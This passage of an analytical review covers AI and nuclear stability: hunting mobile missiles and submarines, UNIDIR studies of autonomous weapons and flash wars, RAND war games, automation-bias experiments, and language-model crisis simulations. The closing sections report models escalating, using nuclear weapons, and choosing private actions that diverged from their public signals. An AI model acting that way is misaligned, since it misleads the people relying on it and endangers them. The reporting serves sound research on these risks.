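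The estimates may have risen partly because Iran recovered launchers. Israel Hayom's *Iran still has thousands of missiles, can restore launchers* (2026) reported in April that Iran could bring launchers out of underground storage. The estimates may also differ in what they include, since a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance is out of action but not destroyed.

Iran's methods were mostly simple. Its crews fired and then moved, which made the launchers as hard to track as those of the Houthis in Yemen, according to the American local news outlet KQ2. The attackers increasingly bombed tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that might reopen them. Iran also used many decoys, and Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that American officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real.

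Fixed targets fared much worse. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, quotes the American commander, Admiral Cooper, as saying that the campaign damaged or destroyed over 85 per cent of Iran's missile, drone and naval defence industry. "Damaged or destroyed" is a looser standard than "destroyed", but the contrast is still what one would expect if movement and concealment gave mobile targets much of their protection.

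This is fairly good evidence that mobile missiles remain hard to eliminate. The attackers had weeks to search with few air defences to stop them, and Iran's launchers revealed themselves whenever they fired. A nuclear force could stay hidden until its government ordered it to retaliate. But there are important differences from a nuclear first strike:

- The attackers used conventional weapons. Nuclear warheads could destroy launchers over a wide area and might collapse tunnels that survived ordinary bombs.
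- A surprise attack might catch launchers in their garrisons, whereas Iran had time to disperse and bury them.
- A state with only a few nuclear launchers could not afford to lose as large a share of them as Iran did, even on the estimates most favourable to Iran.

The figures also come from anonymous officials, often through two news organisations, and none of the accounts separates the contribution of AI from that of aircraft, satellites and spies. They show that the whole system fell well short of finding every moving target, but not how much AI helped.

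### Searching the sea

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Sound does, so navies mainly search for submarines with sonar, either listening for the noise they make (passive sonar) or sending out pulses of sound and listening for the echo (active sonar).

Boulanin and colleagues thought autonomous craft could help find submarines because they can stay at sea for months, go where a crew would be in danger and may be cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. In *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, Reddie and Goldblum (2019) also thought such craft could transform anti-submarine warfare, with AI combining data from many sensors. The craft could sweep the open sea or wait in narrow passages that submarines have to use, but the naval experts SIPRI consulted were extremely sceptical about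 sweeping the open sea.

The mathematics of searching explains both views. A searcher can find a stationary object for certain by sweeping the whole area in parallel lines. A submarine may move into water that the searcher has already covered, so the chance of finding it rises more slowly and never reaches 100 per cent. If *T* is the time a complete sweep would take, the usual formula for the probability of detection after time *t* is:

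*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A search that lasts as long as one complete sweep has a 63 per cent chance of finding a submarine. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a 95 per cent chance takes about three times as long, and a 99 per cent chance more than four times as long.

In an invented example, 1,000 drones search 10 million square kilometres of ocean at 10 kilometres an hour. If each could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it within about six days. If each could hear it only 1 kilometre away, they would need about two months for the same chance. Large numbers of drones can therefore make an impossible search manageable, but only if each one has a useful detection range.

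Stefanick argues that passive detection ranges have shrunk because submarines have become quieter, despite improvements in sonar and signal processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Active sonar can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the sonar from much farther away and avoid it.

False alarms are as serious a problem at sea as on land. Search software classifies sounds as submarines or background noise thousands or millions of times an hour. It must be sensitive enough to detect the submarine without overwhelming operators with false alarms. In the hypothetical search, one false alarm per drone per day would produce about 6,000 false contacts in six days.

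### From detection to tracking

A single sighting of a submarine helps an attacker only briefly, because the submarine keeps moving. If it travels at 10 kilometres an hour, it may be anywhere within 100 kilometres of the sighting ten hours later. This growing search area protects submarines just as it protects trucks carrying missiles, and a disarming attack would have to locate many submarines at the same time.

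Stefanick gives several reasons why underwater drones would be poor at following them:

- Passive sonar mainly shows the direction of a sound, so a single drone has to manoeuvre much more nimbly than the submarine to work out its position.
- Drones typically have less endurance than a nuclear submarine and would struggle to match its speed quietly for weeks.
- Several drones could combine their bearings, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal them.

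Software that tracks submarines has to decide which new contact belongs to which earlier one. Above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, it can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. The software also can't control ocean noise or the submarine's behaviour.

The best counterexample is from the Cold War, when American attack submarines could follow Soviet missile submarines for long periods. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could "do a body count" of the Soviet submarines and had an attack submarine following those at sea. The Soviet submarines were noisier than the American ones following them. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

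His case is weaker for China than for Russia. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged China's Jin-class missile submarine easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Some Chinese sources put the Jin's noise level close to that of the American Los Angeles class. China has probably improved its submarines since, but public evidence about noise levels is rough, and both governments have reasons to misrepresent the noise levels.

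### Chokepoints and protected waters

Finding submarines takes much less searching when they pass through a narrow passage. China's submarines can reach the Pacific from the East China Sea through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. Chinese researchers have calculated how well American and Japanese acoustic sensors there might detect a submarine. Fixed sensors are much better suited to a chokepoint than to the open ocean, because they don't have to follow submarines and can send their data through cables.

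The obvious response is to stay out of the passage. Russia and China already keep missile submarines in waters near their coasts, called bastions by strategists, where aircraft, ships and attack submarines protect them. American missile submarines rely on having tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in.

Stefanick treats the hunt for a missile submarine inside a bastion as two random searches, with an American attack submarine looking for the missile submarine while the defender's sensors look for the attack submarine. If the sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which the intruder finds missile submarines, the defender has a three-in-four chance of making the first detection. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors, which are easier to install and maintain near home.

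A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past those sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". Stefanick therefore expects the technology that worries submarine crews to help protect them more than it threatens them.

Bastions have disadvantages too. They tie up ships and aircraft that the navy might need elsewhere, and they concentrate missile submarines in waters where a conventional war might also take place, which raises the risk of inadvertent escalation.

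### The argument over transparent oceans

Recent studies disagree, though the more detailed ones tend to conclude that submarines will remain hard to find. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

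David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, argues that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines. He suggests that swarms of uncrewed craft might carry sensors that could "in theory" detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away, and that ordinary internet cables could "in principle" register the pressure waves from a submarine passing above. Stefanick regards the magnetic and electric disturbances from a submarine as small and detectable only nearby. A public trial against a quiet submarine could help to settle their disagreement about range.

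Others expect the danger to come more from networks than from any single sensor. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In a 2025 exercise, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. This shows that China takes the idea seriously, but an exercise between partners provides little evidence about whether China could find an American missile submarine that is trying to hide.

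Australian studies also differ on whether missile submarines will become easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". Earlier in the same series, the naval historian Norman Friedman expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable, because better knowledge of the ocean would help crews choose places where they were hard to find.

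Stefanick and Sanchez have the better case for now, because they deal with the whole problem of finding and tracking a submarine, whereas the claims for new sensors mostly concern a single detection under favourable conditions. Their confidence about the next two decades or more is harder to justify, because navies keep their best results secret and a large network of mediocre sensors could achieve more than tests of individual sensors suggest.

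### Geist's case for deception

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist makes a more general argument that applies to both trucks and submarines. One chapter is about strategic stability in a "deception-dominant world". Lin identifies two main reasons why Geist doubts that computers can remove the fog of war.

The first is unreliable data. A sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted the information. The analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same quality cannot prove that theory correct.

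The second is computational complexity, the way in which some problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. Suppose satellites photograph 20 identical launchers at two different times. There are more than two billion billion ways to match the launchers in the first picture with those in the second. Good algorithms can find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility. With three or more pictures, no known method can guarantee the best answer quickly in every case. (The example is an illustration and does not come from the book.)

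Lin points out that the argument from complexity concerns the worst case. An attacker may not face the worst case, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This is a serious weakness in the argument, since computers regularly produce useful answers to problems that are intractable in theory. But a nuclear first strike has unusually strict requirements, because if an approximate answer misses two launchers, the defender could use them to destroy several cities. The defender can also create difficult cases on purpose, for instance by moving identical vehicles past each other under cover.

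In a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes the "fog-of-war machine" as the book's most inventive proposal. This deception system combines AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the idea as a reason why nuclear deterrence might hold despite advances in AI.

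The campaign in Iran supports the part of this argument about countermeasures. It provides little evidence about AI-generated deception, because the reported methods were using decoys, hiding in tunnels and driving away. If those methods can still frustrate two advanced air forces, a defender may not need fog-of-war machines yet.

Deception can save launchers from an attack without deterring it. Suppose an enemy's software reports the positions of all 50 launchers, but 30 of the objects it has found are decoys. The 30 real launchers it missed would survive, but an enemy that trusted the software might attack because it expected no retaliation. To deter the attack, the defender would have to convince the enemy in advance that many of its targets were false, without revealing which ones.

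## UNIDIR's technical studies and table-top exercises on autonomy

UNIDIR studied how autonomous weapons behave and how much control people should keep over them, whereas RAND and SIPRI mostly studied how AI might affect nuclear forces. UNIDIR's work is the main source from these years on two of the six mechanisms: a lower threshold for using force and unplanned interaction between autonomous systems.

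### Research for diplomats

UNIDIR chose its subjects largely to suit the diplomats at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. The diplomats wanted to know whether such weapons could comply with the laws of war, who would be responsible for an unlawful killing, and what human control would mean in practice. In 2021 UNIDIR published a guide that sorted its findings by the topics on the diplomats' agenda.

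In April 2016 UNIDIR told diplomats that the debate about risk had concentrated on the legal and ethical problems of weapons that work as intended, with little attention to strategic and unintentional risks. In his talk *Unintentional risks* at the same event, John Borrie of UNIDIR defined such risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended.

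### Why complex systems have accidents

This work starts from UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper relies on sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one spreads quickly to the next. People can often rescue a complex system that works slowly, because they have time to find out what is wrong, and they can prepare for the failures of a fast system if it is simple. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, they have no time to work out what is wrong. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their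 instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work.

Backups can make a system less safe, because each one adds parts that may interact with the rest and people who trust a backup may take more risks. UNIDIR's paper applies this to the human supervisor, whom some diplomats saw as a backup for the machine. A person watching an autonomous weapon may not notice in time that it has gone wrong, and UNIDIR warns that supervisors could become scapegoats for machines they cannot understand.

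High reliability theory, a more optimistic view, holds that good organisation can make even very dangerous technology safe. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than expected. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a book on nuclear weapons, and UNIDIR leans towards the more pessimistic one. A crew's safety culture does little for a weapon that operates far from any crew. The enemy is also trying to make the weapon fail, and a commander may choose to keep radio silence rather than monitor it.

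Perrow's theory explains how accidents happen but does not predict how often. An "inevitable" accident might happen every year or once in ten thousand years, and a government deciding whether to deploy a weapon needs to know which. But high reliability theory gives little reason to expect safety when enemy forces meet. Carrier crews are safe partly because they practise together constantly, which hostile forces cannot do.

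### Two systems that passed their tests

Hidden interactions are especially hard to find when the machines belong to different owners. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard 2017) gives a civilian example in which two online booksellers used automatic pricing, and a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed.

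Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose one program always charges 99.8 per cent of its rival's price, and the other always charges 127 per cent. Both rules make some commercial sense. Together they multiply the price by about 1.27 in every round, so a $40 book passes $23 million after 56 rounds. A test of either program against a seller with a fixed price would find nothing wrong. (The percentages are illustrative.)

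Something similar could happen between weapons. In this invented example, states A and B both claim an island. A guards its ships with autonomous patrol boats, and B watches them with autonomous armed drones.

1. **Testing.** A tests its boats against crewed ships and its own drones. B tests its drones against its own air defences. Both systems pass, but neither state can test against the other's software, which is secret.
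2. **Crisis.** Relations worsen and both governments put their forces on alert. A's boats now track any aircraft within 10 kilometres. B's drones now treat a tracking radar as a threat.
3. **Contact.** A boat turns on its radar to identify a drone. The drone's software classifies this as preparation to fire, so it jams the radar and summons three more drones.
4. **Feedback.** The jamming also cuts the boat's link to its operator. Without a link, and with four aircraft approaching, the boat's rules tell it to defend itself. It shoots down a drone, and the others sink it.
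5. **Confusion.** The exchange has taken 40 seconds. A's commander knows that the boat lost contact and sank. B's commander knows that A fired first. Each side's records show that its own machines followed their instructions.

This case is neither clearly accidental nor clearly inadvertent escalation, because nothing malfunctioned and nobody decided to attack. Each commander must still guess whether the other side acted intentionally.

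Suppose B's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that A plans to attack that week, and that a planned attack would certainly begin like this. If A is not planning an attack, there is a 5 per cent chance that the machines will cause the same incident by mistake. After the incident, the probability that A planned it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), or about 83 per cent. If the machines had only a 1 per cent chance of making this mistake, the probability would be about 96 per cent. More reliable machines would cause fewer incidents, but each one would look more like an attack. A could explain that the incident was a mistake, but an attacker trying to gain time would say the same.

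At UNIDIR's event in 2016, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called this kind of exchange a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused in financial markets. His CNAS paper, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), assumes that the weapons can do their basic job lawfully under most conditions. This assumption is sensible because the danger in the example does not depend on badly made weapons.

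The comparison with markets is only partly convincing. Trading programs interact constantly, while the weapons of two hostile states may rarely meet, and commanders can forbid their weapons to fire first. But a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, and no one has similar authority over two opposing navies. The example also ends with a lost boat and a lost drone, and governments would have to make several more bad decisions before it became a war.

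### Hackers and shared code

Vignard points out that someone could also cause a flash conflict deliberately. A hacker who altered how one side's weapons classify radar signals could start the exchange without firing anything. The commanders would then have to decide whether the cause was an error, an order or an intruder, who might work for a third country.

The risk of hacking is well established for ordinary weapons. After reviewing American weapon systems in 2014, the Pentagon's head of testing concluded that nearly all of those tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Vignard sees no reason autonomous weapons would be immune, and their faults could go unnoticed for longer because people interact with them less.

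She also describes a dilemma for armed forces that buy these weapons. If all the weapons run the same code, one flaw affects them all. If they run different code from different suppliers, they may interact in unexpected ways and even fire on their own side. Testing every combination would be slow and expensive.

Cyber operations are becoming more autonomous, which further shortens the time for human judgement. In a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, machines found and repaired software flaws within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. Edward Snowden alleged that an American programme, MonsterMind, might strike back automatically at the source of an attack. A mistake about the source could send the counterattack to the wrong country. His allegation is weak evidence that such a system existed, though the DARPA competition demonstrated some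 of the technology it would need.

### Swarms and bad data

A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate their actions with little central direction. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) explains that a person cannot steer each robot separately, so they have to give orders to the group. Algorithms then divide up the tasks and set the spacing and flight paths. The robots may follow a leader, or settle on a plan by voting or bidding for tasks.

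There seems to be no general method for working out how a swarm will behave from the rules each robot follows. A swarm of 50 robots contains 1,225 pairs that could affect each other. If it meets an enemy swarm of the same size, there are another 2,500 pairs, none of which anyone has tested. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not think this makes human control impossible. In 2020 they described swarms as brittle and not yet in operation, so their study is better evidence of a design problem than of an immediate danger.

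Other UNIDIR studies deal with what commanders can know about a machine in advance. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) separates predictability from understandability. An AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does what it does. A system can have one quality without the other. A drone might avoid civilians in every test for reasons nobody can identify, which leaves its operators unsure whether it will avoid them in a new city.

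Who can predict the weapon's behaviour also matters for escalation. A commander wants to know what it will do but does not want the enemy to know. UNIDIR had noticed these conflicting aims in 2016 but had not drawn the strategic conclusion that the secrecy which makes a weapon effective also makes its mistakes harder for the enemy to recognise.

*Known Unknowns* (2021), by Arthur Holland Michel, explains why good test results may not predict performance in war. According to UNIDIR, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in its development. Smoke, damage, unfamiliar equipment and deliberate deception can prevent this. Developers know that failures will happen but cannot predict which ones. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on roads where nobody was trying to deceive them, and the company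 still wanted considerably more testing.

Bad data can also make many machines fail together. If 100 drones have learned from the same flawed data, they may all attack at once when the flaw matters, which would look to an opponent like an ordered attack. If the drones make independent mistakes instead, one may attack the wrong target while the others behave normally, and the opponent can see that it has malfunctioned.

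### Do uncrewed weapons make force easier to use?

Armed drones raise a different problem, even without autonomy. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (Woodhams and Borrie, 2018) studied remotely piloted aircraft. Governments may think these aircraft are less risky to use because they put no pilot in danger, but the other side may still retaliate, and it may not be able to tell whether a drone is armed.

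Woodhams and Borrie were particularly concerned about the lack of shared rules. States were using drones mostly in secret and setting their own principles as they went, so one government could intend a flight as a mild warning while another took it as a serious attack. They listed several recent incidents in which drones had increased tension, including one in which an Indian drone crossed into Chinese-controlled territory after a technical failure. In 2018 the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, also asked whether reducing the risk to personnel made states more likely to start a conflict.

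There is a good argument on the other side. A government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge, so it may find it easier to do nothing. Whether drones increase the overall danger then depends on how much more often governments use them. Suppose a state flies two crewed missions a year near a rival, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious clash. Its yearly risk is about 10 per cent. If it switches to drones with a 1 per cent chance per flight, ten flights a year carry about the same risk, but 30 flights raise it to 26 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

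UNIDIR ran a small exercise on the question in Geneva on 20 November 2018. Four teams of diplomats and military advisers played opposing states in two scenarios that Scharre had prepared (Herby 2018, *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs*). The teams reported their moves to a control group, which passed the results to the other side. UNIDIR called it a table-top exercise, but the competing moves make it closer to a war game.

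In the first scenario, two states disputed an island. Only one team sent an armed drone, and it used the drone for surveillance. Other teams thought a drone would be a weak way to assert a claim, or feared that the other side would shoot it down and the dispute would escalate.

The second scenario was a civil war in which neighbouring states backed different ethnic groups. Three of the four teams used armed drones. They valued the anonymity and expected less pressure to escalate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. The fourth team sent military advisers openly. It wanted people at risk because an attack on them might bring its state into the war, which made its commitment more believable.

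Herby concludes that restraint may prevail between states, while drones may be the preferred weapon in a complicated civil war. The conclusion about civil war supports the threshold argument, since some teams said that drones made a proxy war easier. The conclusion about restraint is less informative than it looks, because UNIDIR had told the teams to avoid direct armed conflict. The teams also disagreed about whether the loss of a drone was a serious event that deserved an aggressive response or just a lost piece of equipment. The exercise had four teams and one day of play, so it can show that such disagreements are possible but not how common they are.

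### What 198 experts would accept

UNIDIR's largest exercises were about human control. Between September 2020 and June 2021, it held six for different regions, with 198 experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some participants and UNIDIR invited others. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) lists 71 of the countries, including five nuclear-armed states but not China, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

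All four scenarios took place on land in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were in it, whether the attacker knew its location, and how much danger there was to civilians and civilian buildings. For each scenario, UNIDIR asked participants to choose the most suitable level of human control at every step of an attack:

- **Full direct control:** a person operates the system.
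- **In the loop:** the system works by itself, but a person must approve specific actions.
- **On the loop:** the system works by itself, while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Off the loop:** nobody supervises the system.

Technical experts judged suitability by what was already feasible or soon would be, military experts by what would be useful, and lawyers by what would be legal. All three groups answered first in general terms and then for each scenario. Finally, they rated how much factors such as the terrain and the type of target had influenced their answers.

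| Step | Typical view |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Most open to autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop. Lawyers preferred in the loop where civilians were in more danger |
| Make the final checks | Where civilians were in more danger, lawyers leaned towards direct control, while the others would also consider in the loop |
| Attack | Strictest control in most scenarios. Where the location was known and the risk to civilians low, views divided almost equally among all four options |
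| Assess the result | Widest range of views, with military experts the most willing to accept autonomy |

Few participants chose either full direct control or no supervision for the whole attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues report no consensus, and no scenario in which participants would clearly permit or prohibit every degree of autonomy. Yet they conclude that systems which carry out the whole process without human control are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. This conclusion is stronger than the findings support, and it fits poorly with SIPRI's 2017 survey, which found that some loitering weapons could already select and attack targets by themselves.

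The exercises are good evidence of what a large and varied group of experts considered acceptable, but not of how autonomous weapons behave, because no machine took part. An expert who finds supervision acceptable may be assuming that the supervisor will notice a mistake in time, which accident theory disputes. Persi Paoli and colleagues used the scores to start discussions and did not intend them for statistical analysis.

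The table-top exercises are even weaker evidence about escalation. Their scenarios began after the war had started and omitted the enemy's capabilities, information that some participants considered essential. UNIDIR also excluded decision-support systems, cyber weapons and autonomous surveillance. RAND's war game on autonomous forces came closer to addressing how an opponent would react.

### Later tests and UNIDIR's later work

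Tests from 2025 and 2026 only partly support UNIDIR's warnings about unpredictability. The US Air Force's DASH experiments indicate that software can become reliable at a well-defined military task faster than UNIDIR's early papers might suggest, but the experiments do not show how the software would behave in a situation nobody had planned for.

Performance still varies greatly with the situation, as the language-model agent's uneven results in WGSR-Bench showed. Users could have predicted little about how the agent would do in the next scenario from its average score, a problem that *Known Unknowns* describes. Bad data also still cause problems for advanced armed forces, as Iran's decoys showed in 2026. None of this evidence comes from opposing states' autonomous weapons interacting, so the argument that unplanned interaction is a risk still depends mostly on accident theory and on what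 happens in markets.

UNIDIR's work has expanded beyond weapons. According to UNIDIR, a 2023 study covered the use of AI in 18 military tasks outside the use of force, and another that year surveyed the risks of AI to international security, including escalation. UNIDIR's view of human control has also become more specific. A 2022 report on the screens and controls that connect operators to autonomous weapons found that the value of these interfaces depends on training, design and the setting in which people use them, so having a person in front of a screen is not enough to ensure human control.

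The researchers also began to look for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a state's behaviour easier for others to interpret. Two simple ones would help in the island example without requiring A or B to reveal any code: a minimum distance between uncrewed craft and a direct telephone line between the two naval commands.

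## War games and experiments on machine advice and escalation

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND used a war game to explore how autonomous systems might affect deterrence. The game was the main attempt in these years to play out a conflict between forces that included such systems. The conflict was conventional, so the game is relevant to nuclear war only for the stages that might lead up to one.

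### RAND's game of 2020

The players could give their systems more or less autonomy as the conflict went on. Wong and colleagues drew four main lessons from what happened:

- The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.
- Players changed the autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment.
- Crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.
- Replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment.

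The first two lessons are worrying in combination. A player who gives machines more freedom to look determined also gives them more opportunity to escalate before anyone can intervene. The last two are hard to reconcile. If an enemy takes crewed forces more seriously because the deaths of their crews would demand a response, the ally they protect should also notice the difference between crewed and uncrewed forces.

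Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals deterrence relies on, especially attempts to de-escalate. They presented this as an implication for deterrence, separately from the lessons of the game.

The game used no real autonomous weapons, so its designers had to assume how they would behave. If they assumed that machines respond faster than commanders can, some escalation through speed was almost inevitable. The players' use of autonomy settings as signals is more informative, because the players chose to do it. Still, a single game can only show that something is possible, since another group of players might have left the settings alone.

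In a second RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones. Unlike the first project, this one wrote its assumptions about the machines' abilities into the rules and combat statistics. Other researchers can change these numbers and play again, which makes the assumptions easier to test, but the games covered small ground battles, not crises between governments.

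### Do people defer to machines?

Bad machine advice is dangerous only if people accept it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people do so in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with a national-security theme and received advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

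Many senior officials probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group most prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes. Other research suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so the result may not apply in a nuclear crisis. The Patriot incidents of 2003 are more realistic evidence about soldiers than any survey, but they are two cases rather than an experiment.

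### Threats from an automated arsenal

In RAND's game, players used autonomy to show resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz have since tested whether a threat from an automated system would impress its targets. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, most of the literature on AI and future war had focused more on risks and ethics than on bargaining advantages.

In the theory behind the test, a threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. That would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to take the consequences into account. Handing the launch decision to a machine can therefore make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

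In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

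| | Study 1, September 2023 | Study 2, February 2024 | Study 3, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Design | Each person saw one threat. The text stressed that Putin or a computer would make the final decision | The same, without that sentence | Each MP saw both threats, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent for both |
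| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The public found the automated threat more believable but did not reliably become more willing to back down, while the MPs became more willing to back down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for retreating. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. The MPs' answers do not support the original theory's claim that automation would work by making the threat more believable.

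Their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, is less careful. It reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, as if both results held for both MPs and the public.

The experiment also leaves out one of the hardest steps for the side making the threat, which is convincing its opponent that the system is on. Respondents learned this from their own intelligence agencies, whereas a real government would have to work out whether the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such uncertainty could weaken the threat. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the public still supported defying Putin, depending on the version.

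The accident question is useful evidence on trust because the public expected more mistakes from the computer, whereas automation bias would have led them to expect fewer. However, the question was about an enemy's machine with a nuclear weapon, and people may trust software chosen by their own staff much more.

These results matter mainly because they suggest that a government might deliberately give up its own time to reconsider in order to frighten an opponent. The first study also found no significant increase in support for military spending or in the perceived threat from Russia, so automating a threat may have fewer drawbacks for the aggressor than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

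### The first tests of language models

Researchers began testing general-purpose language models in simulated crises soon after they came into wide use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries. All five models escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete. The study also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

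The March 2024 version of *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues) compares 107 national-security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The results depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the team directly or first simulated a discussion among the team's members.

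That last finding matters for anyone buying such a system, because two advisers built on the same model could give different advice if only one of them simulates a debate first. The broad agreement between the models and the experts is just as important as the finding that the models were more aggressive, which later writers have tended to cite.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

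The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads against State Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army. Alpha's leader was cautious and worried about his image, while Beta's was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Each turn had four steps:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
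2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.
4. **Result.** The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, which stood for strategic advantage in general. Both sides could lose forces.

Models chose from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. All-out conventional war scored 100 and limited nuclear use 450. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Nuclear moves, even signals, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

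| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games reaching 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, both through accidents |

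Claude's actions usually matched its signals at low levels of conflict, but often went beyond them once a crisis became nuclear. Gemini was erratic throughout. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when there was no deadline, but escalated sharply when there was one.

None of the three models ever made a concession, although the ladder had eight options for doing so, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices.

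Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although the models were prompted to consider explaining them to the other side, none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. If governments behaved the same way, a hotline between naval commanders would do little good, because nobody would use it to admit a mistake.

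### What the 95 per cent means

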